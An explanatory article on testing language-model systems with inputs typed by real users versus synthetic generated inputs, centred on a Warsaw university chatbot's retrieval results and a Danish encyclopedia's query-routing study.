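# Testing Language-Model Systems on Inputs Typed by Users and on Synthetic Inputs

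## What a test split measures and who writes its inputs

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies, universities and hospitals build these models into larger systems, such as a chatbot that answers students' questions, a search tool or an agent that edits code. The usual way to test a system is to give it a set of inputs, grade the responses and report the share that pass. Developers keep those inputs out of development because if they adjust a system until it handles certain questions, its success on those questions is weak evidence of how it will handle others. The data reserved for measurement is called the held-out split.

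Holding data out guards against tuning to the test, but it does not make the test resemble real use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that the items in any test are a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Developers can keep that sample untouched and still have drawn it from the wrong set. The same system can therefore score well on one held-out split and poorly on another, often because the splits differ in who wrote the inputs and why.

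### Where the inputs come from

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks (published tests for language models) from leading conferences. The builders wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of them, reused items from older benchmarks in 42.6%, and had a language model generate items in 31.2%. Many combined these methods. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

A user-typed split holds inputs from people who wanted something from a system, and the simplest source is the log of a system already in use. The Allen Institute for AI runs Asta, a research assistant with one tool for finding papers and another for answering scientific questions. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released 258,935 queries that people typed into Asta between February and August 2025, all from users who had opted in. Logs preserve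 the request mix, meaning the share of each kind of request, but what people type also depends on the product. Queries average about 5 words on Semantic Scholar, the institute's older search engine, compared with 17 for the paper finder and 37 for the question-answering tool. A log from a search box may therefore be a poor guide to what people will type to an assistant. People also resubmit near-copies of their own queries, which is one reason to split logs by user and date.

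Before a system is released, it has no user logs, so test questions have to come from elsewhere. For a chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology, Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, surveyed enrolled students for questions they had recently needed answered, and kept 322 questions from 89 respondents. The questions reflect real needs, but the students typed them into a form from memory. Testers can also recruit professionals to bring their own work. *MedArena* (2026) compares models on clinicians' own queries. Only about a third of these queries concerned medical knowledge and evidence, the main subject of most medical tests, and another third concerned treatment and guidelines.

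Annotators write inputs because someone hired or asked them to, and their inputs can differ from those of people who need an answer. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) discusses a well-known set of questions about photographs. Helping blind people was part of the motivation, but sighted crowd workers wrote the questions, under instructions to stump a "smart robot". When another project collected questions from blind people, many were incomplete or conversational, and 21% required reading text in the picture. Models built for the crowd workers' questions performed poorly on them. For Spider, a benchmark for querying databases in plain language, 11 computer science students wrote 20 to 50 questions for each of 200 databases, with instructions to cover certain patterns of database code. Some of their questions read like that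 code translated into English.

Scripted prompts make the wording even less like ordinary speech. In one collection of booking dialogues, crowd workers read a prompt about finding a restaurant and typed "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and colleagues think most people would have typed "Chinese food".

The remaining sources make up synthetic splits and don't need a person to type the inputs. Rules and templates are the oldest of these sources. A small grammar can generate endless instructions such as "open the yellow door, then go to the key behind you", but its vocabulary is limited to a few dozen words, and larger grammars tend to produce sentences that nobody can follow. Language models write far better prose, but a model that generates a question from a document already has the answer, and the question tends to be complete. Kucia and Gawlik contrast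 a typical generated question, "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?", with questions students wrote, such as "Session end date?" or just "Timetable?".

Test builders can instruct a model to be terse. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives a model explicit rules for clinical shorthand, which shorten "What's the creatinine?" to "Creatinine?". Whether such rules reproduce real users' habits has to be measured, and matching the average is not enough. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), model-written keyword queries averaged 6.5 words and queries from the logs of a Danish search system averaged 7.0, but single-word queries made up 8.8% of the logged queries and only 0.2% of the generated ones. Giving the model examples from real people helps. *CASTLE* (2026) scores sets of search queries by their statistical distance from real users'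 queries, where zero is a perfect match. A generator that worked without examples scored 12.91, one that started from survey answers scored 1.01, and the survey answers themselves scored 0.15.

A fixed list of inputs cannot reproduce a user's side of a conversation, because the user's second message depends on the system's first response. Testers can take a recorded conversation and have the system supply the next turn, but de Vries and colleagues observe that they then never find out whether it recovers from its own mistakes. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play, say, a customer who wants a refund, and it can reply to whatever the system produces. However, it still works from a brief, much as the crowd workers did with their restaurant prompts.

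### Two meanings of "expert"

People who recommend testing on "expert" inputs may mean inputs from users with professional knowledge of the subject, which is the sense that matters for a medical or legal tool. They may instead mean inputs from users who have worked with the system every day for a year but may know little of the subject. The two kinds of knowledge change what a person types in different ways.

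People who know a subject use more technical terms and ask harder questions about it. White, Dumais and Teevan (2009), in *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, studied search logs in medicine, finance, law and computer science. According to the summary in *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025), the experts wrote longer queries and were 50% more likely than novices to use specialist terms. The best figures on difficulty come from *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which matched 583,043 opening prompts to the users' job titles. The prompts came from a service that gives contributors to the data company Scale free access to leading models for everyday use. Of the medical prompts that medical professionals typed, 61.2% were rated high difficulty, as were 50.7% of lawyers' prompts on legal matters. Clinicians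 asked an unusually large share of the questions about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, and very few of those about sleep, exercise or skin complaints. The difficulty gap between professionals and everyone else was smaller in software.

Professionals also leave things out. A one-word question like "Creatinine?" works between colleagues who have the same patient's chart open, and a developer who reports a crash to a coding agent may see no reason to describe a repository the agent can read. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests that developers typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated the problem with little or no other information, leaving out the steps to reproduce the fault and the desired behaviour. The same was true of 7% of the tasks in two standard coding benchmarks.

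Experience with the system also changes what people type, as they learn what kinds of input work and what else the system can do. Haddad and colleagues followed the same users from their first query to beyond their tenth. Broad exploration of a topic fell from 61.2% of queries to 53.5%, while requests for evidence or a citation rose from about 6% to nearly 10%. Some users pasted in whole paragraphs of a draft and added a question at the end. Queries made up only of keywords remained common even among experienced users.

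Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among requests for a task, the share that named the action wanted ("translate", "summarize") fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Part of that fall is due to longer conversations, in which "try again" is enough, but among opening messages the share still fell from 67.6% to 55.4%. Sentence fragments and pasted text with no instruction both became more common. Šekrst and Karlić say their design cannot distinguish new users from old users with new habits, and ChatGPT's user base grew enormously in those two years, so these changes may not mean that people learned the model could infer what they want. The logs from Asta are better evidence on this point because they track the same people over time.

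Šekrst and Karlić expect technical users to move in the opposite direction, towards long and explicit prompts, and a preliminary sample connected with a ChatGPT discussion forum supported this. The developers in Kim and colleagues' data don't fit this pattern well. The most likely explanation is that people who trade prompts on a forum are displaying their skill in a way that someone in the middle of fixing a bug is not. The developers' working sessions are the better guide to what a coding agent will receive.

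A query's prose is not a reliable sign of its writer's expertise. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) studied people taking a test with an AI assistant's help. The novices wrote longer queries with more jargon than the experts did, and judges rated the novices' queries as more expert. The experts used the assistant mainly to check answers they already had. A test split meant to represent expert users therefore needs a record of who the users were.

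### The score as a weighted average

All of this reaches the final score by two routes, and a little algebra keeps them apart. Sort the requests in a split into kinds, numbered by $k$. Let $w_k$ be the share of requests of kind $k$, and $s_k$ the system's success rate on that kind. The overall score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k .$$

The weights come from the split, and the success rates come from the system together with the particular inputs. Take one synthetic and one user-typed split. The gap between their scores is exactly

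$$S^{\text{syn}} - S^{\text{user}} = \underbrace{\sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{syn}} - w_k^{\text{user}}\right) s_k^{\text{syn}}}_{\text{mix part}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^{\text{user}} \left(s_k^{\text{syn}} - s_k^{\text{user}}\right)}_{\text{within-kind part}} .$$

The mix part is what the system loses because users send the kinds in other proportions. The within-kind part is what it loses because users' requests of a given kind are harder for it than the synthetic ones of that kind. (Either can be negative, in which case the system gains.)

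Suppose system A succeeds on 90% of detailed requests and 50% of terse ones, while system B succeeds on 84% and 60%. In the synthetic split, 90% of requests are detailed and the rest are terse, but 70% of real users' requests are terse. System A scores higher on the synthetic split, 86% to 81.6%, but would succeed less often than system B on real users' requests, 62% to 67.2%.

| Requests, detailed / terse | System A | System B |
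|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 (synthetic split) | 86.0 | 81.6 |
| 30 / 70 (users' mix) | 62.0 | 67.2 |
| 30 / 70, with A at 45% on users' own terse requests | 58.5 | 67.2 |

A developer who chose by the synthetic split would pick A, which is the wrong system for these users. Only the mix of requests differs between the top two rows; the systems are the same. A leads when more than 62.5% of requests are detailed, and B leads when fewer are. In the bottom row, users' terse requests are also harder for A than the synthetic ones were, so it solves 45% of them instead of 50%. A's total drop is then 27.5 points, of which the change in mix accounts for $0.6 \times 90 - 0.6 \times 50 = 24$ and the harder terse requests account for $0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$. Reweighting the synthetic results to the users' mix would have predicted 62 for A, which is still too high but much closer to the actual 58.5 than the original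 86.

The division depends on which success rates the formula uses and, even more, on how the kinds are defined. Had the formula valued the change of mix at users' success rates instead of synthetic ones, the same 27.5 points would have split into 27 and 0.5. When Kim and colleagues reworded benchmark tasks to resemble developers' real requests, without changing the tasks themselves, success rates fell by 6.4 points on average. All of that fall is within-kind if the kinds are "bug fix" and "new feature", but it counts as mix if they are "detailed" and "terse", as for A and B. If users send a kind of request that the synthetic split lacks, there is no synthetic success rate to put into the formula. For example, 7.5% of the Warsaw students' questions were about the academic calendar, and these had no counterpart among the generated questions.

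Real data can rarely be separated as cleanly as A and B, but researchers do try to separate them. Kucia and Gawlik found that their system's drop on students' questions persisted after they controlled for the category of question, so the mix of categories cannot be the whole cause. Anthropic (2026) made a similar comparison in its usage data, between two groups of users rather than two splits. People who had signed up for its assistant Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 with further controls, including country and choice of model. Most of the advantage therefore does not come from the experienced users' choice of tasks. It may not come from practice either, because people for whom Claude worked badly will have left before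 the six months were up, and because Claude itself judged whether conversations were successful.

### Construct validity and ecological validity

Psychologists met these problems long before language models existed, and one of their terms, construct validity, is now common in writing about tests of AI. It is the degree to which a score supports a particular claim, so it depends on the claim as well as the test. A high score on questions generated from every page of a university's website is good evidence that the chatbot can find any page when the question is well formed, but much weaker evidence that students will get their answers. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered some evidence for the construct validity of the benchmark, and that 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

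Ecological validity concerns how closely the conditions of a test resemble those of use, and so whether its results apply there. Bean and colleagues count it as one aspect of construct validity. Malaviya (2025), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Evaluations of Language Models*, traces the idea to the psychologist Egon Brunswik in 1955. In an early paper on ecological validity for language interfaces, de Vries and colleagues (2020) recommend that researchers start with a group of people whom an interface would help with some task, collect conversations in which a hidden human operator plays the machine for those people, train a model on the conversations, and then let the same kind of people try it.

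They list five ways in which benchmarks depart from this: synthetic language, artificial tasks, contributors who are not prospective users, scripts that prime the wording, and interfaces that allow only a single turn. Even benchmarks drawn from search engine logs, which they regard as much better than the rest, are limited to a single turn. This limitation matters because in one corpus of conversations about a database, 36% of the questions depended on earlier parts of the conversation. They advised making the test realistic first, because natural data are expensive and a test needs far less of them than training does. Developers can continue training with whatever data they have.

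A score can be meaningless even when the test inputs are realistic. If half of a library's users ask for the opening hours, a program that prints the opening hours in reply to everything scores 50% on a test split of those users' questions.

When some user-typed inputs exist but too few for a full test, a more modest check is whether synthetic inputs rank systems in the same order as the user-typed ones. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) applies this check to queries from people trying to identify something whose name they can't recall. The researchers rank several search systems on real queries from question-and-answer sites, rank them again on simulated queries, and correlate the two rankings. A and B would fail this check. A synthetic split that overstated every system's score by 30 points would pass it, so agreement in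 ranking helps in choosing a system but not in predicting how often it will fail. The check also depends on the quality of the real queries. For some East Asian languages the sites yielded too few, so the researchers added queries machine-translated from English.

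## A university chatbot tested on generated questions and on students' questions

MiNIonek, a chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology, answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships, syllabi and administrative procedures at the Faculty of Mathematics and Information Science. Kucia and Gawlik tested its search component before the chatbot had any users, using questions that a language model had generated from the faculty's documents and questions they had collected from students. Depending on the configuration, the search found the right page for 82% to 90% of the generated questions. It found the right page for 53% to 55% of the students' questions, excluding nearly half of them because they had no right page.

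### How the search works

Language models do not reliably know a particular faculty's current deadlines, so MiNIonek searches the faculty's web pages and PDF documents and gives the results to a model, which writes the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Kucia and Gawlik graded only the search, so their figures measure how often the model received the right page, not how often it answered correctly.

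Dense retrieval searches by meaning. A model trained for this turns every page and the question into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search returns the pages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It can find a page that shares no words with the question, but it can miss rare terms such as a course code.

Sparse retrieval looks for the question's own words. The standard formula is BM25, which scores a page $d$ for a question $q$ by adding up a contribution from each word $t$ in the question:

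$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs on the page, and $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for words that occur on few pages. $|d|$ is the page's length, and $L$ is the average length. The constant $k_1$ limits how much repeating a word can raise the score, and $b$ sets how much the score penalizes long pages. A word that is not on the page adds nothing to the score, even if a synonym is there. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026) gives an example from physics, where BM25 cannot detect that "beam-induced background" and "backgrounds from muon decays" are about the same thing.

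Hybrid retrieval runs both searches and merges the results. A common method gives a page $1/(60+r)$ points for being in position $r$ of a list and adds its points from the two lists. A page that comes fifth in both lists gets 0.031 points and ranks above a page that comes first in one and fortieth in the other, which gets 0.026. Merging can therefore raise a page that one search ranked badly or lower a page that one search ranked first. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) measured both effects on seven document collections. Its best hybrid beat dense retrieval on average in all seven, but ranked the relevant documents worse on 8% to 21% of queries. The points method, which much search software recommends, did worse than dense retrieval on average in five of the seven.

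The main measure in the Warsaw study is Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right page is among the first five results. The page's position within those five does not affect the score.

### The two sets of questions

Kucia and Gawlik generated 1,851 questions with Gemini Notebook, Google's assistant for working with documents. They kept its default settings to imitate a practitioner who wants a benchmark quickly. Two annotators, who study at the faculty and had curated the chatbot's documents, then matched the students' questions to the pages that answer them. They found a page for 165 of the 322 questions and none for the other 157. The generated questions also draw on 165 pages, by coincidence.

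| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share needing the most requested page | 5.5% | 25.3% |
| Share needing the top three pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share in the three largest topics | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| No static page with the answer | 0% | 49% |

(The page counts and shares for students are based on the 165 questions with a page.)

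A randomly chosen generated question is longer than a randomly chosen student question more than nine times out of ten. The topics also differ, because the generator spreads its questions over the documents, while students ask about whatever they have to deal with that week. Class schedules make up 27.0% of students' questions and 8.3% of generated ones. Internships are more common among the generated questions (9.7%, against 2.2% of students' questions), as are thesis procedures (6.3%, against 1.2%). Students need the academic calendar page most often.

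### The drop in Hit@5

Kucia and Gawlik tried three configurations, all with the same embedding model. ChromaDB and Qdrant are two databases for storing and searching embeddings.

| Search | Hit@5, generated | Hit@5, students | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, in ChromaDB | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Dense, in Qdrant | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, in Qdrant | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

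The score fell by 29 to 37 percentage points. The student set is much smaller, but the drop is far too large to be the result of an unlucky sample. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 questions from the generated set and scored the hybrid search on each. Its score averaged 0.896 and never fell below 0.824, compared with 0.527 on the students' questions.

The drop also remained after controlling for topic, and it appeared in six of the seven largest topics that the sets share. The exception was class schedules, the topic students ask about most. A broad keyword was enough to find the main schedule page, while the search performed poorly on the generator's overly elaborate questions. Whether a short question is hard therefore depends on whether one obvious page answers it.

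The topics are broad, though, and even within a topic, students' questions may differ from the generated ones in the pages they call for as well as in their wording. *Out of Style* (2025) isolates the effect of wording by rephrasing the same questions. Changing their formality reduced Recall@5, a measure similar to Hit@5, by 40% of its original value on one well-known set of web questions. The average loss across all the study's datasets and types of rewording was 15%. In the same relative terms, the Warsaw losses are 36% to 41%. Wording could explain all of that if students' phrasing is as damaging as the worst case, but the average effect would leave more than half of it unexplained.

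### Does the ranking invert?

Kucia and Gawlik conclude that the ranking of the configurations reverses, with hybrid search best on the generated questions and dense search in the same database best on the students'. Dense search's lead on the students' questions is 0.545 to 0.527, or 90 hits to 87 on 165 questions. The evidence for this lead is strongest if dense search succeeded on every question that hybrid search did, plus three more. Even then, if the two methods were equally good, all three differences would favour the same method a quarter of the time, as often as three tossed coins land alike. The evidence is weaker if hybrid search also found some pages that dense search missed. The order also depends on the cut-off, since hybrid search leads 53 to 52 when only the first result counts.

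The data do support the conclusion that the hybrid's advantage disappeared on the students' questions. It led by 4.7 points on the 1,851 generated questions, a lead far too large to be due to chance. The same lead on the students' questions would have been about eight questions, but the hybrid finished three behind. It could still have a small real advantage that the students' questions were too few to reveal, but a developer who chose hybrid search because of the generated questions would have expected a better result on the students' questions.

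Oddly, the scores for hybrid search on students' questions match those for dense search in ChromaDB to three decimal places on all five measures in the paper. Hybrid search ran in Qdrant, so if its sparse component had made no difference, its scores should have matched those for dense search in Qdrant, but they don't. The match with ChromaDB may be chance or an error in the table. Kucia and Gawlik describe the three configurations as virtually identical on these questions and do not discuss the exact match.

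Kucia and Gawlik also report that always returning the five most requested pages, whatever the question, scores 0.545 on the students' questions, as good as the best search they tried. The same list scores 0.233 on the generated questions. Picking the five pages requires knowing what the students asked, so a list drawn up in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The fixed list also doesn't help anyone who needs one of the other 48 pages. If each of the 53 pages counted equally, however many students wanted it, the list would score 9%. Reporting this kind of average alongside Hit@5 would show whether the search helps with less common requests.

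When so many questions concern so few pages, a different design may be needed. In *Marcel*, Trienes, Derzhanskaia and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot for applicants to Marburg University. They worked with university staff to write 36 frequently asked questions, linked each to the pages that answer it, and had the system match an incoming question to the nearest one. They tested this on questions from students' emails. With a combination of BM25 and dense search, recall in the first five results was 0.50. Replacing the dense search with the list of frequent questions raised it to 0.77. That gain is much larger than any difference between dense and hybrid search in Warsaw. A test with questions spread evenly over every page would probably have hidden the gain, because 36 entries cannot cover every page.

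In Qdrant, hybrid search took 1.7 times as long as dense search. Kucia and Gawlik's figure of up to eight times compares hybrid search in Qdrant with their fastest configuration, dense search in ChromaDB. About half of that 2.4-second difference comes from the change of database. The rest may be peculiar to this installation, since Chauhan and Agarwal measured 1 to 4 milliseconds for a typical BM25 search on a desktop computer and less than a tenth of a millisecond for merging the lists.

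### Why word matching stopped helping

Kucia and Gawlik attribute the change to length, because BM25 can match many keywords in a long generated question but very few in "Session end date?". They cite Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, for the idea that hybrid search helps more as queries get longer, but that study tests neither BM25 nor hybrid search. There is little direct evidence that this holds in general. When Chauhan and Agarwal tried to predict which queries hybrid search would harm, query length was among the least useful of their 17 predictors. In *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026), a sparse method (a trained one, not BM25) did best on short, keyword-like queries.

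Vocabulary is at least as good an explanation as question length. A model that writes a question from a page tends to reuse the page's words, and BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question. Students write in their own words and may not know what the faculty calls the form they need. In the Warsaw data, the generated questions are longer and presumably also closer to the documents in wording, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

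A generator with more controls could show whether vocabulary is the cause. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) presents one built for this kind of test. DataMorgana has one setting for search-style queries of fewer than seven words and another for whether a question uses the document's terms or avoids them. For a document about the Amazon's "average discharge", a question that avoids its terms would ask how much water runs through the river. If hybrid search kept its lead on short questions in the documents' own words and lost it on long questions in other words, vocabulary would be the cause.

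DataMorgana also shows that some of the contrast in Warsaw comes from one tool's default behaviour. Users of DataMorgana can set the share of each type of question and each type of person asking, so a generated set need not be wordy or evenly spread. But they still have to choose those shares, and Kucia and Gawlik object that configurable generators in general depend on somebody's assumptions about future traffic.

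### Questions with no page to find

All of the Hit@5 figures exclude the 157 questions without a page. Some depended on the student's personal circumstances, some needed live data that the documents don't contain, and others were too ambiguous to match to one page. Questions on the most popular topics were the least likely to have a page. Only 47% of the questions about class schedules and 30% of those about syllabi and electives had a static page.

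Counting all 157 questions as misses would lower the best search's score to 90 out of 322, or 28%. That fairly measures how often the search leads a student to a page with the answer, but not how often the chatbot succeeds, because the chatbot can also respond well without finding a page. It may be right to answer "Timetable?" by asking which year the student is in, or to pass a question about someone's own scholarship to the office that holds the file. Leaving these questions out would be no fairer, since students do ask them.

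Let $u$ be the share of the 157 questions that the chatbot handles acceptably, and suppose, generously, that it answers correctly whenever the search succeeds and fails whenever the search does. Its overall success rate is then

$$S = \frac{165}{322}\times 0.545 + \frac{157}{322}\,u \approx 0.28 + 0.49\,u ,$$

which can be anything from 28% to 77%. The study has no estimate of $u$, because it did not grade responses. The choice between dense and hybrid search, which the paper spends much more time on, moves $S$ by less than one point.

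Of the 95 questions that Trienes and colleagues took from emails, 19 had no answer in the chatbot's documents. They kept these in the test and checked whether the model declined to answer them. The model they deployed declined 63% of them and attempted 80% of the answerable questions. A smaller model from the same family declined 91% but attempted only 44% of the answerable questions, so comparing refusal rates on unanswerable questions alone would have favoured the wrong model. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a more recent benchmark, accordingly reports correct refusals and attempts at answerable questions separately.

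Better search can improve refusals too. When Trienes and colleagues replaced the search with one that returned only relevant pages, another model's correct refusals rose from 68% to 93%, though these rates are rough because there were only 19 questions. Misleading pages were already a problem in 2023, when Chen and colleagues gave six models only documents that were relevant to the question but did not contain the answer. The best model declined to answer only 45% of the English questions.

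Responses other than refusal can also be acceptable. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, sort unanswerable requests into six kinds and define acceptable responses to each. For a request like "Is a pet allowed?", which doesn't mention a place, the system may decline, ask for the missing detail or give a balanced reply. They combine the results into one score, with a weight of 0.7 for correct answers to answerable questions and 0.3 for acceptable responses to unanswerable ones, and advise users to choose weights that suit their application. Weights based on the Warsaw survey would be about 0.51 and 0.49.

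Standard generated sets contain no unanswerable questions. Each question is written from a page that contains its answer, so the test doesn't penalize a chatbot that never declines to answer. Peng and colleagues show that a model can also generate unanswerable requests, but measuring how common they are requires questions from users. The 49% also depends on what information the chatbot can access. If the faculty connected MiNIonek to its timetable system, many of these questions would become answerable.

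### How far the survey stands in for real use

Kucia and Gawlik's respondents were filling in a form, not using a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that survey fatigue may have made the questions terse. The Marburg emails, also written by students, suggest that the setting matters a great deal. The questions in them had an average length of 43, apparently counted in words and punctuation marks. Students explain their situation when they email a university office, but may write only "Timetable?" when asked to list recent questions. Messages to a chatbot could fall anywhere between the two.

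A survey also collects questions one at a time, so the Warsaw test could not have found problems with follow-up questions that depend on earlier messages. The Marburg chatbot struggled with such questions when 27 people used it over two weeks, because its search returned irrelevant pages. The Warsaw test's confidence intervals are also somewhat too narrow, since they treat several questions from one respondent as independent.

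The labels depend on individual judgement because only one annotator labelled each question, apart from the joint review of questions that touched on more than one procedure. There is therefore no measure of how often the two annotators would have disagreed about which questions had a page. The respondents were the chatbot's intended users, but they were not experts on the faculty's rules. An experienced administrator would probably use the official names of forms and procedures, which might well restore some of BM25's advantage.

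### Generated questions as a coverage test

Kucia and Gawlik think developers should keep using generated questions to test how well the search covers the whole collection. The students' questions cannot test this because answering them required only 53 pages. If the chatbot had failed to index the page on thesis procedures properly, a test made up of students' questions might have missed the fault, leaving the few students who needed that page to discover it. In *Coverage, Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that retrieval tests should be built around the structure of the document collection so that no part of it goes untested.

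Generated questions can also be good enough for some design choices. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared retrieval settings, such as how many passages to pass to the model, and found that their rankings on generated and human-written questions were moderately to highly similar. Retrieving more text usually gave the best results on both sets of questions, a pattern that is easier to reproduce than a difference between two good search methods.

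The paper ends with a checklist for developers who have no users yet. They should generate questions to check coverage, and collect 50 to 100 questions from intended users or people who can stand in for them. They should then compare the two sets by topic, length, pages needed and the share of questions the documents can answer. The search method they finally choose should suit the users' questions and take speed into account. Before release, the system needs rules for when to decline a question and when to hand it to a person.

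Fifty to 100 questions are enough for most of this. A sample of 100 would estimate the share of unanswerable questions to within about 10 points either way, and would easily reveal a difference in length like the one in Warsaw. Choosing a search method takes more questions. If half of the questions have no page, only 25 to 50 remain for measuring Hit@5, and even with 50 the margin of error on each score is about 14 points either way. Kucia and Gawlik had 165 and still could not tell whether dense or hybrid search was better. A developer with a small sample can use it to rule out a method that fails badly on users' questions, then pick the faster or simpler of those that remain.

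## Generated search queries and the systems they favour

When Kucia and Gawlik moved from generated questions to students' questions, hybrid search lost its lead, but they had too few student questions to show which method was better. *The Coverage Illusion* covers a question-answering system that the Danish National Encyclopedia runs over about 240,000 articles. It compares 1,000 logged queries with three synthetic sets of the same size, and the better design changes between synthetic and logged queries.

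### Four sets of queries to one encyclopedia

The real queries came from the encyclopedia's search logs. A typical one is "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy). For the synthetic sets, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 an article and some real queries as examples of style. Despite the examples, it wrote long, chatty requests. One was for a yes-or-no answer, with a brief justification, on whether impressionism broke with earlier painting. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewrote each request once as a short keyword phrase ("impressionism French painting 19th-century style") and once as a conversational question.

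| | Logged | Chatty | Keyword | Conversational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single words | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Three words or fewer | 27.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.6% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Well-formed sentences | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Keyword style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |

Queries in the keyword set and the logs have similar mean lengths because the very short and very long queries from real users offset each other in the average. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was instructed to write 5 to 10 words, produced far fewer of either. Real users also mix keywords, fragments and full sentences, while nearly all of the keyword set is in one style.

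### Choosing a search method before or after searching

The encyclopedia's system declines to answer when its search returns no documents. The researchers tried five search methods. Three search with the query as typed, and hybrid search was the best of these. The other two have a language model rework the query first. One adds related terms. The other, HyDE, has the model write an imaginary article that would answer the query, then looks for real articles with similar embeddings. Hybrid search returned documents for 72.2% of the logged queries and HyDE for 86.4%, but a response took 37 seconds with hybrid search and 96 seconds with HyDE.

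Using HyDE only where it helps would take less computation. One way to do this is routing, where a classifier picks a method based on the query before any search runs. Another is a cascade, where the system runs hybrid search first and stops if that returns any document. If it returns nothing, the system tries adding related terms, and then HyDE.

A language model graded each response from 1 to 5 on whether the sources supported it and whether it answered the question. The score was the average of the two grades, and a response that declined to answer scored 1.

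| Queries | HyDE for every query | Cascade | Time the cascade saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 3.944 | 4.084 | 31.8% |
| Chatty | 4.607 | 4.559 | 29.8% |
| Keyword | 4.610 | 4.471 | 29.1% |
| Conversational | 4.610 | 4.620 | 41.9% |

A developer who looked only at quality on the keyword set would have used HyDE for every query. On real users' queries, that system scores 0.14 lower than the cascade and takes almost 50% longer. The keyword set is the closest to the logs in mean query length, but its results for these two systems differ most from those on the logs. The conversational set looks nothing like the logs, but its results are closer because they show the two systems nearly tied.

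HyDE does worse on real queries mainly because it disturbs searches that already work. Hybrid search found documents for 722 of the logged queries. The two methods tied on 59.6% of these, hybrid search did better on 21.2% by an average of 2.0 points, and HyDE did better on 19.3% by an average of 1.3. Someone who types "human anatomy" has almost given the article's title, and searching with an imaginary article on the subject can turn up related articles instead. The researchers think HyDE's effect depends on how well a query's vocabulary matches the articles, not on the query's length.

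Routing barely helped on any queries. In a test on all four sets combined, limited to queries where the choice of method mattered, the best classifier scored 4.269, compared with 4.258 for using HyDE every time. On the logged queries, it scored 3.954, compared with 3.944 for HyDE. Almost three quarters of the pooled examples were synthetic, and HyDE was the best choice for 60% to 75% of those, but for only 43% of the logged ones. The classifier then sent more than 90% of 5,000 fresh logged queries to HyDE. Retraining it on logged queries alone lowered its score to 3.920.

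The researchers conclude that it is impossible to tell from a query's text whether the encyclopedia has a matching article. That is plausible, but the retraining used only 609 queries, and none of the routers had access to a list of article titles.

The paper's best-known claim is weaker than the results in the table above. The paper states that synthetic queries suggest a language model's help is needed in over 90% of cases, while only 27.8% of real queries need it. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search returned nothing. The 90% appears to come from a different measure, the share of synthetic queries for which HyDE returned something (93% to 95%). Hybrid search returned documents for 62% to 79% of each synthetic set, so by the measure used for real queries, 21% to 38% of synthetic queries needed help, a range that includes the real figure. HyDE does add more to hybrid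 search's coverage on the keyword set (32.9 points) than on logged queries (14.2 points).

Even the 27.8% depends on counting any returned document as a success. Hybrid search found documents that the grading model rated at least 4 out of 5 for only 56.9% of logged queries. The scores also depend on the encyclopedia's rule of declining to answer when it finds nothing. A system that answered from the model's own knowledge would lose less when a search failed, which would change the value of each method.

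### Systems related to the model that wrote the queries

Generated queries might also favour systems that use the same language model as the generator. Researchers have tested this with the 2023 deep learning track of TREC, a search competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organizes. Five groups entered 35 systems for searching 138 million passages. The organizers combined queries typed into Microsoft's search engine Bing with queries that GPT-4 and T5, a smaller and older model, had written from random passages (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*).

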